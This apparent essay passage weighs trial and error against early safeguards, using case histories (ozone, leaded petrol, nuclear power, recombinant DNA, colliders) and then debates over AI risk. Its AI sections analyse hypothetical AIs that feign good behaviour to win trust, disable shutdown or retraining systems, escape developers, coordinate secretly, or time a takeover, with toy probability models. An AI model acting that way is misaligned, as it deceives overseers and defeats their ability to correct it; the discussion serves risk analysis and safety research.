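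Governments dealt with CFCs quickly by the standards of such disputes. The United States banned them from most aerosol cans in 1978. British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985, and countries adopted the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987, thirteen years after the first warning. Every country has since ratified it. The first version required rich countries only to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century, but later amendments required a complete phase-out. Agreement was easier because a few chemical companies made most of the CFCs and could hope to sell the substitutes. The damage also depended on chemistry rather than on how people behaved, so a government that stopped production could be fairly sure of the result.

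The atmosphere recovers much more slowly. In *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*, WMO, the UN's weather agency, reports that since peaking around 2000, ozone-depleting substances over Antarctica have fallen by only about a third relative to their level before the hole appeared. A 2022 scientific assessment expected ozone to return to its 1980 level by about 2040 outside the polar regions, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over the Antarctic, 79 years after the treaty.

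A single year's measurements can still give a wrong impression of the ozone layer's recovery. The 2025 Antarctic ozone hole was among the smallest in decades. The mass of missing ozone peaked at 36.7 million tons, compared with an average of 50.1 million in 1990–2010 (WMO, 2026). The 2026 hole, however, was the seventh largest since satellite monitoring began in 1979. The UN's Ozone Secretariat attributes its size mainly to unusually strong winds around Antarctica, which trapped cold air, and considers the recovery on track.

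The treaty also exempts ozone-depleting chemicals that factories use as raw material for other products, because negotiators wrongly expected only 0.5% to escape and this use to decline. Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026), in *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer*, put the typical leak at 3.6% and find that production is rising. They estimate that, if nothing changes, these leaks will delay the ozone layer's recovery over the middle latitudes by about seven years.

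Nobody could have written a rule to protect the ozone layer in 1930, so governments could have avoided only the thirteen-year delay after 1974. The case is good evidence that a late correction can leave damage lasting most of a century, but weaker evidence that an early safeguard would have prevented that damage.

### Leaded petrol: early warning, slow correction

Warnings about leaded petrol came soon after it went on sale in 1923. People had known since antiquity that lead was poisonous, and in October 1924 five workers died at a New Jersey plant that made the additive. The manufacturer suspended sales, and in May 1925 the US Surgeon General called a conference, where several health experts warned that exhaust could slowly poison the public. A government committee then examined drivers and garage workers for a few months. It found no good grounds for a ban but recommended further research.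 Sales resumed in 1926, and Robert Kehoe, whose work the lead industry paid for, did most of that research.

The US Environmental Protection Agency ordered the first general reductions in the lead content of petrol in 1973, and the country banned leaded petrol for road vehicles in 1996, 71 years after the conference. Algeria, the last country to sell it, stopped in 2021. The average amount of lead in Americans' blood fell by 78% between the late 1970s and about 1990, mostly because of the change in petrol, but this could not undo the harm lead had already done to the brains of children who grew up breathing it.

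Parson points out that a newly discovered harm can come from a substance already known to be dangerous at higher doses. Leaded petrol, which he doesn't discuss, is an example, and so was harder to regulate than it first appears. In 1925 everyone agreed that concentrated lead could kill a factory worker. They disagreed about what small doses would do to millions of people over many years, and a study lasting a few months couldn't settle that. The industry could therefore treat the workers' deaths as a problem of factory safety.

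The two cases also differ in how much control governments had. CFC producers could make money from the substitutes, whereas the company that sold the lead additive depended on it for most of its business. Leaded petrol is the better case for early safeguards, because in 1925 people knew enough to suspect the danger, few cars needed the additive, and engineers knew other ways to prevent engine knock.

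### Precaution built into machines and routines

Nuclear power was Collingridge's strongest example, but Parson counts it as one of the successes, along with civil aviation. Engineers can't foresee every way such complicated systems might fail, and serious accidents are so rare that most operators never see one. But engineers can add several layers of protection so one failure doesn't lead to disaster. There are relatively few nuclear plants, and airliners have standardised designs, so technically skilled organisations can monitor them and pass on what they learn. The possible disasters are also so frightening that hardly anyone opposes strict safety rules in principle.

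The accident at Three Mile Island in 1979 exposed the public to so little radiation that no deaths are projected. Parson gives a similar projection for the public at Fukushima in 2011, plus one or two cancer deaths among workers. The evacuation did more harm than the radiation. He cites about fifty deaths among ill and elderly evacuees, and local authorities have since linked more than 2,300 deaths to the disaster's aftermath, including the strain of long displacement. A dangerous design, poor training and reckless operation together caused the Chernobyl accident in 1986. About 35 people died soon afterwards, and one UN-backed estimate projects about 4,000 more deaths from cancer, although estimates vary widely.

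Parson compares this with American coal power, whose air pollution killed an estimated 13,200 people in 2010. He imagines replacing every coal plant with Soviet reactors and Soviet operators, and suggests that the country could have three Chernobyls a year and still save thousands of lives. On his own figures, three Chernobyls would kill about 12,100 people, so the switch would save about 1,100. The comparison also leaves out the land that people would have to abandon. Still, it illustrates that a familiar technology can do more harm in normal use than a feared one does in its worst accident.

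Aviation's safety record is more convincing than nuclear power's because it rests on far more trials. Airlines make tens of millions of flights a year, and investigators study even failures that hurt nobody. The world's nuclear plants have run for about 20,000 reactor-years, with one accident on the scale of Chernobyl. At that rate, the roughly 440 reactors now operating would have one such accident every 45 years on average. But one accident is very little evidence. Even if all reactors were alike, the true rate could be almost five times as high, or about one accident every ten years. Modern designs should do better than Chernobyl's, though that judgement rests mainly on engineering rather than on the accident count.

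Parson notes that protections against the dangers of nuclear waste and the diversion of nuclear material into weapons aren't yet as strong. Much of the precaution in both industries also came from experience. American nuclear companies, for example, set up their main organisation for sharing safety lessons in 1979, after Three Mile Island. Early safeguards had kept most accidents small enough to learn from.

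### Recombinant DNA: rules before any known harm

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms and put it into bacteria. Some of them worried that an altered microbe might escape and spread a disease or a cancer gene. Nobody had been hurt, and there was no evidence that anyone would be, but in July 1974 a group led by the biochemist Paul Berg published a letter asking colleagues everywhere to put off certain experiments, including ones that would give bacteria new toxins or new resistance to antibiotics.

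About 150 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 to discuss the risks of recombinant DNA research. They agreed that most of the research could go ahead if the precautions matched the estimated danger. Low-risk experiments needed little more than ordinary good laboratory practice. Riskier ones needed sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside them, and the most dangerous experiments should not be done. The US National Institutes of Health based its 1976 guidelines on this approach and later relaxed them.

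The pause doesn't seem to have held the field back for long, since human insulin made by bacteria was on sale by 1982. The pause worked partly because the researchers knew one another and mostly depended on public grants, which a government can withdraw or attach conditions to. Parson adds that a small expert community can debate a danger in detail without much inflammatory rhetoric.

These advantages don't guarantee agreement. Parson's grouping also includes experiments that make dangerous flu viruses spread more easily between mammals, and biologists have never agreed about them. The US government suspended funding for some of this work in 2014, resumed it in 2017, and ordered another pause on dangerous experiments in May 2025. Unlike the early fears about recombinant DNA, the concern here is that an experiment might produce the dangerous virus it was designed to produce.

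### Colliders: analysis before the first trial

Brookhaven National Laboratory and CERN each built a particle accelerator that would smash heavy nuclei together at higher energies than any earlier machine. A few physicists thought it was worth checking whether a collision could start a process that would destroy the Earth. Others considered this impossible or too unlikely to merit attention.

Physicists couldn't answer the question with a small trial, because one collision might be enough to start the process. They had to rely on theory and on comparisons with nature. They pointed out that cosmic rays, fast particles from space, have struck the Moon for billions of years without destroying it. This is a good argument, but the comparison isn't exact, because debris from a cosmic-ray collision usually keeps moving fast, while debris in a collider can be almost at rest and so has more time to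 interact with the matter around it. Parson thinks such comparisons gave only very weak upper limits on the probability of catastrophe.

Even a limit that sounds strict can leave a lot of risk. Suppose an analysis shows that a physics experiment has less than a one in fifty million chance of destroying the Earth. About six billion people were alive in 2000, so the expected loss could still be nearly 120 lives, without counting future generations. The true risk may be zero, but nobody would run an ordinary physics experiment that they expected to kill 120 people.

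The reviews satisfied most of the experts, and the two machines began colliding heavy nuclei in 2000 and 2010. No moratorium was necessary because only these two facilities could do the experiments, and both took years to build. The analysis therefore delayed nothing and cost unusually little for a precaution. It would have been much harder to arrange if hundreds of laboratories could have bought and run their own colliders.

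### Harms that depend on what people do

Parson finds that some technological risks are hard to know in advance because they depend on choices that people make only after they have the technology. Engineers can measure a smartphone's radiation before it goes on sale, but they can't test in a laboratory how many drivers will read messages at the wheel or how the phone will affect teenagers' friendships. Even the effects of a simple improvement can depend on such choices. When cars use less fuel, driving gets cheaper and people drive more, which can cancel up to a third of the saving.

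Technology is also difficult to control. The same phone can call an ambulance or distract a driver, so banning phones makes little sense. A government has to regulate behaviour instead, which means watching millions of people and sometimes limiting freedoms they value. Parson cites the example of firearms, where governments have tried to limit harm by regulating both the object and its use.

The same difficulties are worse when people can't agree on what the technology is. Parson gives genetically modified organisms, synthetic biology, nanotechnology and AI as examples. Each name covers many activities with different risks, but people debate those activities in public as if they were a single technology. A rule that covers everything under the name may restrict harmless uses and miss dangerous ones. It can also go out of date quickly, as when researchers found it easy to work around clumsy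 laws against cloning and stem-cell research.

The term "AI" covers both spam filters and systems that can break into computers. Bommasani and colleagues narrow the subject to foundation models, large general-purpose models that developers adapt for many uses. They discuss thresholds based on how much computing power a developer uses or how many people a model affects, and recommend that governments be able to update both what the thresholds measure and where they are set. Such thresholds make it clearer whom a rule covers, but they don't predict what people will do with a model.

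Parson wrote before today's chatbots existed, and AI no longer fits neatly into one of his types. A few companies train the most capable models in huge data centres, so governments have some of the control they have over nuclear plants. But private money pays for most of the work, so governments can't rely on public funding to control it, which was the easiest way to control recombinant DNA research. Anyone can also copy a model once its developer publishes the weights. Governments can use their control before release to set rules for how companies test and secure models, but many harms from everyday use will still depend on how people respond.

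### Early warnings and false alarms

Early safeguards would be easier to justify if most warnings about new technology were right. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001) examines fourteen hazards that people noticed long before governments acted effectively. Reports of radiation injuries appeared in 1896, the year after the discovery of X-rays. The first clear warning about asbestos came in 1898, but Britain did not ban it completely until 1999.

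A second volume followed in 2013, with a chapter on leaded petrol. According to PreventionWeb's summary, five of its stories show the benefits of responding quickly to a warning. Most of the cases in both volumes, however, are false negatives, where a warning was right and nobody acted on it. While preparing the first volume, the editors asked industry representatives for examples of the opposite mistake, where governments acted against a danger that wasn't real, but received none they considered suitable.

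Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007) looked for such cases in *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*. Hansen and Tickner returned to the subject in the agency's second volume, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, which explains the method. They searched the literature for claims of over-regulation and interviewed experts from universities, industry, campaign groups and think tanks. This gave them 88 alleged false alarms, most of them from a few books and articles by critics of regulation. They counted a case as a real false alarm only if a government had regulated the supposed danger and later evidence gave at least "high confidence" (67% or more) that the danger wasn't real.

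| Verdict | Cases |
|---|---|
| Real risk | 28 |
| Evidence still uncertain or disputed | 32 |
| Government never regulated it | 11 |
| Critics had considered only part of the risk | 7 |
| Reducing one risk would increase another | 6 |
| Truly a false alarm | 4 |

The list of alleged false alarms includes acid rain, global warming and the destruction of the ozone layer, all of which Hansen and Tickner class as real. The four they class as false alarms are swine flu, saccharin, food irradiation and a disease of maize called Southern corn leaf blight. Only saccharin and irradiation involve safeguards against a technology. In the other two cases, the American government acted against a natural disease that did much less damage than feared.

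The American swine flu vaccination programme of 1976 shows how a precaution can do harm. In January of that year, twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey caught a new flu strain that resembled the 1918 pandemic strain, and one died. President Gerald Ford asked Congress for $135 million to vaccinate the whole country. About 40 million people were vaccinated before officials stopped the programme because of reports linking it to Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease. Between one in 100,000 and one in 200,000 vaccinated people developed the disease, compared with fewer than one in a million unvaccinated people. The pandemic never came, and the government faced more than 4,100 lawsuits.

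One adviser had suggested making the vaccine and storing it until there was a clearer sign of a pandemic. This would have spared 40 million people the risk of side effects while keeping the option to vaccinate later. Some officials reasonably worried that distribution would take too long once an outbreak began, since in 1957 the flu had arrived before most of the vaccine. But the advisory committee never properly discussed the idea. Hansen and Tickner think the decision to vaccinate may still have been defensible given what scientists knew then, since a precaution can be sensible even if the danger turns out to be imaginary.

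They also suggest that regulators can catch false alarms quickly, but their own examples don't fit this well. The United States required a cancer warning on saccharin in 1977 because it caused bladder cancer in rats. Scientists later found that the mechanism didn't apply to humans, but Congress kept the warning until 2000. Regulators withdrew permission to irradiate canned bacon in 1968 and didn't approve irradiated spices until 1983. The American government has estimated that the benefits of irradiating food are more than twice the costs.

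### How far can these counts be trusted?

Four of the 88 cases were false alarms, a seemingly low rate of error, but the rate depends on how we treat the 32 undecided cases. If we count only the real risks and the false alarms, one in eight was a false alarm. If we add the undecided cases, the share is 6% if they all turn out to be real and 56% if they all turn out to be false.

The verdicts are also open to dispute. Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, objects that the study calls some highly uncertain risks real, sometimes by treating a statistical association as proof of cause or a regulator's deliberately cautious assumption as a fact. It does look odd that the study lists the flavouring monosodium glutamate as a real risk, since American regulators generally recognise it as safe. But the study also lists the link between mad cow disease and its fatal human form as undecided,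 which seems too sceptical, so the mistakes don't all go one way. Hansen and Tickner acknowledge that other researchers might classify the cases differently.

Whether fear of nuclear power was a false alarm depends on the definition. Critics said that fear of accidents had stopped the United States from building reactors. Hansen and Tickner reply that reactors also produce waste and expensive electricity, and that power companies had already delayed 57 of 191 planned plants by September 1974, more than four years before Three Mile Island. This fairly answers the claim that fear alone ended construction. But high cost isn't a danger to the public, and if people can defend an alarm by pointing to a different problem with the same technology, very few alarms will count as false.

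The way researchers find their cases creates a larger problem. Suppose experts issue 1,000 warnings about new technologies, 50 of them are right, and governments ignore them all. A historian who studies the 50 disasters will find an early warning before each one and may conclude that governments should have listened. But a government that acted on every warning would have taken 950 unnecessary precautions. That might still have been the right choice if preventing a disaster was worth more than twenty times the cost of an average precaution. The historian can't tell, because studying only the disasters leaves out the 950 false warnings.

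*Late lessons from early warnings* has this bias because its editors mostly chose cases that had gone wrong. It provides strong evidence that governments sometimes ignore good warnings for decades, but can't show how often warnings are good. The 88 alleged false alarms have a different bias because critics of regulation picked them, sometimes for political reasons. When a critic includes global warming, the share of alarms that were really false looks smaller. The list also omits mistaken rules that nobody complained about in print. A better test would track the outcome of every precaution that a government adopted in a given decade.

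Hansen and Tickner also attribute the small number of false alarms to courts, cost-benefit requirements and slow procedures, which already discourage agencies from acting on weak evidence. If they are right, the low rate comes from a system that is reluctant to take precautions, and a government that started acting on weaker evidence should expect more false alarms. The study therefore gives less support than Hansen and Tickner suggest to its conclusion that fear of false alarms is misplaced.

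Successful precautions are hard to count because we can't observe the disasters they prevented. No microbe from the early recombinant DNA experiments caused an epidemic. The containment rules may have prevented one, or the experiments may never have been dangerous. Later experience makes the second explanation more likely for most of those experiments, but nobody repeated the riskiest ones without containment to find out.

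Parson raises the possibility that the safety reviews for hazardous research were a kind of ritual and that humanity took a dangerous step and was lucky. The good outcome does little to rule this out. Suppose that before the first heavy-nucleus collisions, someone thought there was a 50% chance that the experiments were perfectly safe and a 50% chance that they carried a 1% risk of destroying the Earth. After the experiments ended harmlessly, that person should still think there was a 49.7% chance that they had carried that risk.

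## Could an AI failure leave no chance to try again?

Physicists had to judge whether the colliders were safe without running a small trial. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of AI, thinks AI developers will be in the same position with far worse odds. He expects them to face a critical try, an attempt whose failure would prevent any further attempt. He made this argument in 2022 in a long list of reasons to expect disaster, and again with Nate Soares in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025).

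### Testing an AI that can't take over

The argument concerns alignment, the work of making an AI pursue the goals that people intend. Developers can safely test an alignment method only on an AI that couldn't kill everyone if the method failed. The method then has to work on the first AI that could kill everyone, because if it fails, nobody will be around to improve it.

The book's online supplement, *A Closer Look at Before and After*, describes a hypothetical country considering making a man called Bob its dictator. It first tests him as mock dictator of a town. Bob behaves well, but he knows that the townspeople are watching and can throw him out, so the test gives little evidence of what he would do with an army. An AI that can't take over is in the same position as Bob in the town.

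Developers could try to fool a weak AI into believing that it can take over, and watch what it does. But an AI that falls for this is less capable than the one they are worried about, and it has only been told about a weapon, whereas a more capable AI might have built one. Developers could also read an AI's internal states and try to predict how it would act if it had the chance. That prediction would depend on a theory of how AI minds change as they become more capable, which developers couldn't fully test in advance either. Even a well-tested theory can fail under new conditions. Newton's mechanics passed nearly every test for two centuries, with small anomalies such as one in Mercury's orbit, but engineers who relied on it to send a parcel to another star at close to the speed of light would fail.

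Yudkowsky's 2022 list gives a further reason to expect surprises. At some level of ability, an AI could start behaving well to win its developers' trust. If this problem appears about as early as the typical alignment problem, roughly half of all alignment problems will first appear after it, when good behaviour is no longer reliable evidence of alignment. The figure of one half is a guess made without any data.

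He thinks alignment is possible. He wrote that people could probably build an aligned superintelligence (an AI far more capable than all of humanity) in six months if they had a textbook from a hundred years in the future. He would also settle for an AI that did a vital job with less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. He thinks developers won't reach even that low standard with current methods, because they have only one critical try and their competitors are close behind.

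### What two space probes illustrate

Yudkowsky's essay *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (2026) explains his argument with examples from spaceflight. It rejects many readers' interpretation that he meant nobody can learn anything about alignment from weaker AI.

NASA's Viking 1 lander had been working on Mars for six years when its battery began to fail. Its engineers had built it to accept new software by radio in case they needed to fix something from a distance. In November 1982 they sent an update to protect the battery. The update accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, and NASA never regained contact.

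Radio updates could fix many of the lander's errors, but not an error in the update system itself, and no technician could reach the lander to repair it. Developers who plan to retrain a misbehaving AI or switch it off also depend on their repair system working. Their position may be worse, because a capable AI might have a reason to disable that system deliberately, whereas a lander could only break its antenna by accident.

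Mars Observer cost $813 million and launched in September 1992. NASA lost contact with it three days before it was due to enter orbit around Mars. The best guess is that fuel and oxidiser vapours leaked past a valve during the 11-month flight, collected in the feed lines and exploded. NASA had experience with earlier probes, tested equipment on the ground and knew the relevant physics extremely well. Yudkowsky credits this knowledge with getting the mission as far as it did. But those tests didn't reproduce 11 months of slow leakage in zero gravity. He thinks the step from a harmless AI to a superintelligence is much larger than the step from a vacuum chamber to space, and that developers understand their AIs far less well than NASA understood its probe.

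The probes show that careful engineers can fail on a first attempt, but Yudkowsky chose them because they failed, so they aren't evidence of how often that happens. Viking 1 also reached Mars and worked there for six years, a fairly good result for a machine that nobody could physically repair.

Some critics reply that AI will improve gradually. *Irretrievability* answers with the fall of France in 1940. France had spent years building the Maginot Line, a chain of forts based on the lessons of the First World War. It left a gap at the Ardennes forest, which its generals expected to delay an army for at least three days. The German army came through the forest one battalion after another, so the invasion was gradual, but France had no time to learn from the first battalions and build more forts. A war can include hundreds of battles and still be a single try for the country that loses it.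 But Germany also had only one try, and its plan worked, so having one try makes failure more serious but not necessarily likely.

### What the critics accept

Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, agreed in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022) that developers have to get alignment right on the first critical try, but disagreed about how much they can learn beforehand. He argued that researchers can build and study small-scale versions of alignment failures, and that early AIs will be able to speed up alignment research before they are catastrophically dangerous. He also argued that an alignment method doesn't need to survive one drastic leap in intelligence, because developers can keep training an AI as it gradually becomes more intelligent.

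Christiano has a good answer to the worry that half the problems will stay hidden. Researchers can study deception in advance by building AIs that deceive. If they fail to solve it, the later problems hardly matter, because deception alone is enough to kill everyone. If they solve it, they can see the later problems and work on those too. But it is hard to know whether they have solved it, because an AI that has stopped deceiving people may look just like one that has got better at it.

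Christiano is still worried. People usually solve technical problems because failures force them to, but companies can probably sell valuable AI without solving alignment, so they may not feel that pressure until it is too late. He thinks this makes the institutional problem vastly harder and the scientific problem only somewhat harder. He also sees a good chance that a catastrophe would look like an abrupt coup. So someone who takes his side still has a strong reason to want early safeguards, which would have to create the pressure that failures normally provide.

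Sam Marks, also an alignment researcher, expects that some AIs will try to deceive people before they are any good at it, which would give researchers a chance to practise. In a 2026 comment on *Irretrievability*, he describes a series of critical tries, one at each new level of capability. Each try carries some chance of an unrecoverable catastrophe, which people can substantially lower by preparing with weaker AIs. The series ends in either a catastrophe or a handover to AIs that can manage the danger themselves. With five levels and a 10% risk at each, humanity has a 59% chance of avoiding catastrophe. If preparation halves each risk, the chance rises to 77%.

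The philosopher Joe Carlsmith makes six points to try to clarify what a critical try involves. First, people make critical tries all the time. Someone who sips from a new bottle of water is betting their life that it isn't poisoned. Second, anyone who wants never to suffer some failure has to avoid it on the first try and on every later one, so the first isn't special. Third, nobody can learn from an existential catastrophe, but this is worrying only if the catastrophe is reasonably likely. A small experiment near a supervolcano is technically a critical try, but it isn't worth worrying about. Even a 1% risk of existential catastrophe, though, would be far too high.

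Carlsmith's fourth point is that people can learn from failures that fall short of extinction, for example by catching an AI that attempts to take over. Fifth, people sometimes get complicated things right the first time, as with the moon landing, because they have practised in similar conditions where less was at stake. His last point is that developers may succeed through luck rather than skill. If an AI trained in the ordinary way never develops a wish to take over, they will be safe even if they have no idea how to remove such a wish. Going ahead before they knew the AI had no such wish would still be a terrible gamble.

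### Four ways for AI to gain a decisive advantage

Carlsmith ties the first critical try to the moment when AI gains a decisive strategic advantage, a position from which one or more AI systems could disempower humanity if they tried. Until then, people are safe because AI can't take over, but afterwards their safety depends on what it chooses to do. The moment may pass without anyone noticing. The change could also be gradual, with an AI's chance of successfully taking over rising from 5% to 50% to 95% over several generations of models.

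He distinguishes four kinds of advantage.

| Who has the advantage | What a takeover requires | How people might prevent the advantage | Time to correct an attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | That agent tries | Keep the rest of the world strong enough to resist any single AI | Perhaps none |
| Several agents that can coordinate | All of them try, and they cooperate | Rely less on AI to restrain AI, and block secret communication between agents | Perhaps none, unless one of them gives the plan away |
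| Several agents, over a short period | They all seek power within, say, a few days, with no shared plan | Very hard, because blocking communication isn't enough | Days |
| Several agents, over a long period | They seek power at different times over months or years, with no shared plan | Notice and contain each attempt before the next | Months or more |

The first row is the usual picture of an AI takeover, and Carlsmith thinks people have a realistic chance of preventing it. But the obvious defence, using other AIs, can lead to the second row. If only a team of superintelligent defenders can stop a superintelligent hacker, the hacker and the defenders together may be able to overpower everyone else. Ordinary software, better physical security and AI tools that don't act on their own could reduce the need for such defenders. Carlsmith still expects that, if development continues unchecked,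 some group of AIs will eventually be able to take over by coordinating.

Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that AIs policing one another would help. They argue in their supplement on *Before and After* that the scheme would itself have to work on the first critical try, and that nobody knows how to make any of the AIs care about people. The first objection is correct, but a scheme that only has to stop the AIs from cooperating may be easier to get right than one that has to make every AI trustworthy.

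The third row shows why it isn't enough to stop AIs from talking to one another. Suppose there are ten AI agents, each with a 10% chance of revolting in a given week, and people could survive any outcome except all ten revolting that week. If the agents decide independently, the chance that all ten revolt is one in ten billion. But a war or a large power failure might give every agent the same opportunity. If there is a 1% chance that week of an event that would make them all revolt, the total risk is about 1%, a hundred million times higher. AIs trained in the same way by one company are especially likely to react alike. One agent's revolt could also set off the others, if they expect to lose their chance once people have dealt with the first.

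Time helps most in the fourth row. If one AI escapes from its developer and another escapes six months later, people may have dealt with the first before the second gets out, but they probably won't have if the escapes are two days apart. This kind of takeover most resembles an ordinary technological risk, and it is the kind where quick detection would help most.

### How far do lessons from weaker AI carry over?

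Both sides agree that a critical try is likely if development continues, and that people can learn something useful beforehand. They disagree about how many of those lessons will still hold once an AI is able to take over.

Whether developers could try again after a failure greatly affects the odds of disaster. Suppose there are ten alignment problems, and each has an independent 30% chance of being fatal if developers learn nothing about it in advance. The chance that none of them is fatal is then about 3%.

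| What developers learn from weaker AI | Chance of surviving |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 3% |
| Enough to halve every risk | 20% |
| Enough to remove 90% of every risk | 74% |
| Enough to remove 99% of every risk | 97% |
| Enough to remove 90% of nine risks, and nothing about the tenth | 53% |
| Enough to remove 90% of five risks, and nothing about the other five | 14% |

Halving every risk makes survival seven times as likely, so one researcher could reasonably call this work extremely valuable, while another could reasonably say that humanity would probably still die. The last row matches Yudkowsky's guess that half the problems stay hidden until late. If Christiano is right that solving deception exposes the other problems, the third or fourth row is more accurate.

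Kraus (2025) reviews Yudkowsky and Soares's book in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* and complains that they never make clear why they expect a sharp divide between AIs that people can safely study and AIs that could kill everyone. They may be assuming that machine intelligence will jump at some threshold, as intelligence did between chimpanzees and humans. Without such a jump, each generation of AI could help to align the next.

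But an AI's behaviour can change suddenly without a sudden jump in its intelligence. Suppose an AI's chance of taking over successfully starts at zero and rises by one percentage point a month, and the AI will act only when the chance reaches 90%. Its power grows steadily, but people watching its behaviour see seven and a half years of cooperation, followed by a takeover attempt that will probably succeed.

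This example assumes an unusually patient AI. Developers replace and retrain their models all the time, so an AI with bad goals may have to act early or lose its chance. Many companies will also be running many AIs. If each of a hundred AIs has an independent 2% chance of making a premature attempt, people have an 87% chance of seeing at least one. Such a visible failure would be valuable, though the AIs people catch may differ in important ways from those clever enough to wait.

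Kraus also doubts that society would ignore the warnings. In the book's story, a company does hardly any safety testing on an AI called Sable, and nobody suspects AI when Sable starts a plague. Kraus finds this implausible in a world that has already been through job losses, AI-assisted crime and public alarm. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that humanity isn't good at responding to shocks. The historical record is mixed, since governments acted fairly quickly to protect the ozone layer but very slowly on leaded petrol.

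Researchers can measure how well lessons carry over between existing generations of AI. Yudkowsky's position gets weaker if methods that work on this year's models keep working on next year's without major changes, and stronger if each generation needs new methods. This evidence can't settle the matter, because the last step adds a real opportunity to take over, which no earlier step had. It would still be odd to ignore it, because results often carry over to untested conditions. Engineers can be fairly sure that a machine built in America will work in Australia without testing it on every continent.

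### Losing influence without a takeover

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, argues that people could lose control of their future through ordinary incentives and small improvements in AI, without any AI trying to seize control. Companies and governments respond to what people want partly because they need people as workers, customers, taxpayers, officials and soldiers. If AI does more of this work at lower cost, they need people less. A government that collects most of its taxes from AI companies and uses AI to run its offices and police could ignore its citizens, even if it still held elections.

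Kulveit and colleagues expect the same to happen in culture as AI produces more of what people read and watch, and they expect the changes to reinforce one another. No single decision in this process is a critical try, because each can be reversed. For example, a firm that replaces its accountants with software can hire accountants again next year. But together, such decisions could take away people's means of reversing them.

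Suppose, for example, that people start with 100 units of influence over their institutions. Reliance on AI takes away 5 units a year, and a determined political movement can win back up to 8% of people's remaining influence each year. At the start, a movement could win back 8 units a year, more than enough to stop the decline. After eight years without a movement, people have 60 units left and can win back at most 4.8 a year, so even their greatest effort can't stop the decline. They passed the point of no return at 62.5 units, halfway through the eighth year, without any particular event to mark it.

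The numbers are invented, and nobody knows whether real societies have such a point. It would also be hard to detect in advance. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that human control may shrink so subtly that people give up their authority before anyone notices. Kulveit and colleagues therefore want researchers to look for the thresholds beyond which human influence is critically weakened, and for ways to tell whether AI is adding to people's abilities or displacing them.

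Jedlička (2026) raises the most serious objection in *Why do we need social singularity?*, arguing that the theory includes feedback that makes things worse but leaves out feedback that makes them better. He expects people who see AI taking their jobs and their say in politics to organise, strike, vote and perhaps riot. Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, argues that technology creates options but people decide whether to use them. He finds it implausible that a whole society would move towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition, and thinks fear of advanced AI could cause a major upheaval before the AI arrives.

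He is surely right that people will resist. Whether they succeed depends on when they do it, because a strike works only if the employer needs the strikers. The workers with the most reason to strike against AI may be the ones it has just made unnecessary. People who profit from AI may also oppose them. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use chatbots, expects that people will compete with teams of humans and AI assistants before they compete with AIs acting alone. The human members of those teams will have a reason to defend the technology. A major social conflict could end with people back in charge, or with a government that uses AI to make sure it never faces another one.

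Another objection is that people can depend on AI without being powerless. Airline passengers can't fly the plane, but they choose where to go, and a regulator can ground the fleet. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) similarly argues that humanity could keep control over the things it cares about without directly controlling AI systems. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts disempowerment as permanent only if people have lost meaningful influence and will never have a realistic way to restore it. It notes that people routinely delegate decisions but can still change the goals and the rules.

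This is a demanding test, and gradual disempowerment may well not meet it. A country could depend on AI for a century and still be able to change course, as long as its voters, courts and armies remain willing and able to enforce a decision. The theory is a good reason to protect those abilities early, but a weaker reason to object to each new use of AI, since most uses leave them unchanged.

### Progress too fast for correction

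Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) raises a different worry, that institutions may be too slow to correct errors even if the AI is aligned. It argues that AI could soon drive a century of technological progress in less than ten years.

The calculation starts with human research effort, which grows by about 4% a year. Forethought estimated in March 2025 that the computing power available for running AI was growing about 2.5-fold a year and that efficiency was improving tenfold. Together, these would let developers run about 25 times as much AI of a given ability each year as the year before. While AI does only a small share of the world's research, this growth has little effect on the total. If AI came to contribute as much as humans and the same growth continued, total research effort would be 13 times as large after one year and over 300 times as large after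 two.

Forethought illustrates the result by imagining the past century compressed into ten years. The first atomic bomb would fall on Hiroshima three months after the Manhattan Project began. The Cuban missile crisis would last 31 hours instead of thirteen days, and President Kennedy would have 20 minutes to decide how to answer an ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that if they had had to decide within 24 hours, their decision would have been quite different and much riskier.

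If technology advanced ten times faster, people would still think and negotiate at roughly their present speed, and parliaments would keep their calendars. This mismatch is the problem, because if everything sped up equally, including people, history would take the same course in less time. Thirteen years passed between the first warning about the ozone layer and the treaty that protected it. At the faster pace, those years would contain 130 years' worth of technological change. A government might still be debating one new weapon when somebody invents the next three.

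More researchers don't produce proportionally more technology, and this is probably the main weakness of the argument. A drug trial takes time no matter how many AIs work on the drug, and someone still has to build the factories. Forethought expects much faster progress in mathematics and computing than in drug development or particle physics, because the first two need fewer slow experiments. People and institutions also delay the use of new technology. If a regulator takes five years to approve a new kind of reactor, the reactor can't do much harm in the meantime. The argument is most convincing for inventions that can spread without permission or large factories, such as software and perhaps some biological weapons.

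AI could also speed up institutions by drafting laws, monitoring new products and warning officials of problems within hours. Forethought accepts that superintelligent advisers might help a lot, but expects human brains and fixed schedules to remain a bottleneck. Some decisions will also come before trustworthy advisers exist. An agreement to share power, for example, may be possible only while nobody knows who will come out ahead, because a country or company with a commanding lead has little reason to sign.

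Speed alone doesn't make an error permanent. A country that passes a bad law in a hurry can repeal it later. A rushed decision does lasting harm only if it kills people, entrenches something or gives somebody enough power to block a later change. Several of Forethought's examples are of this kind, including new weapons of mass destruction, AI-backed dictatorships and the first claims to resources in space. So the argument from speed applies to a limited set of decisions, for which governments could prepare in advance, and many others can be left to trial and error.

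### Which conditions for trial and error fail?

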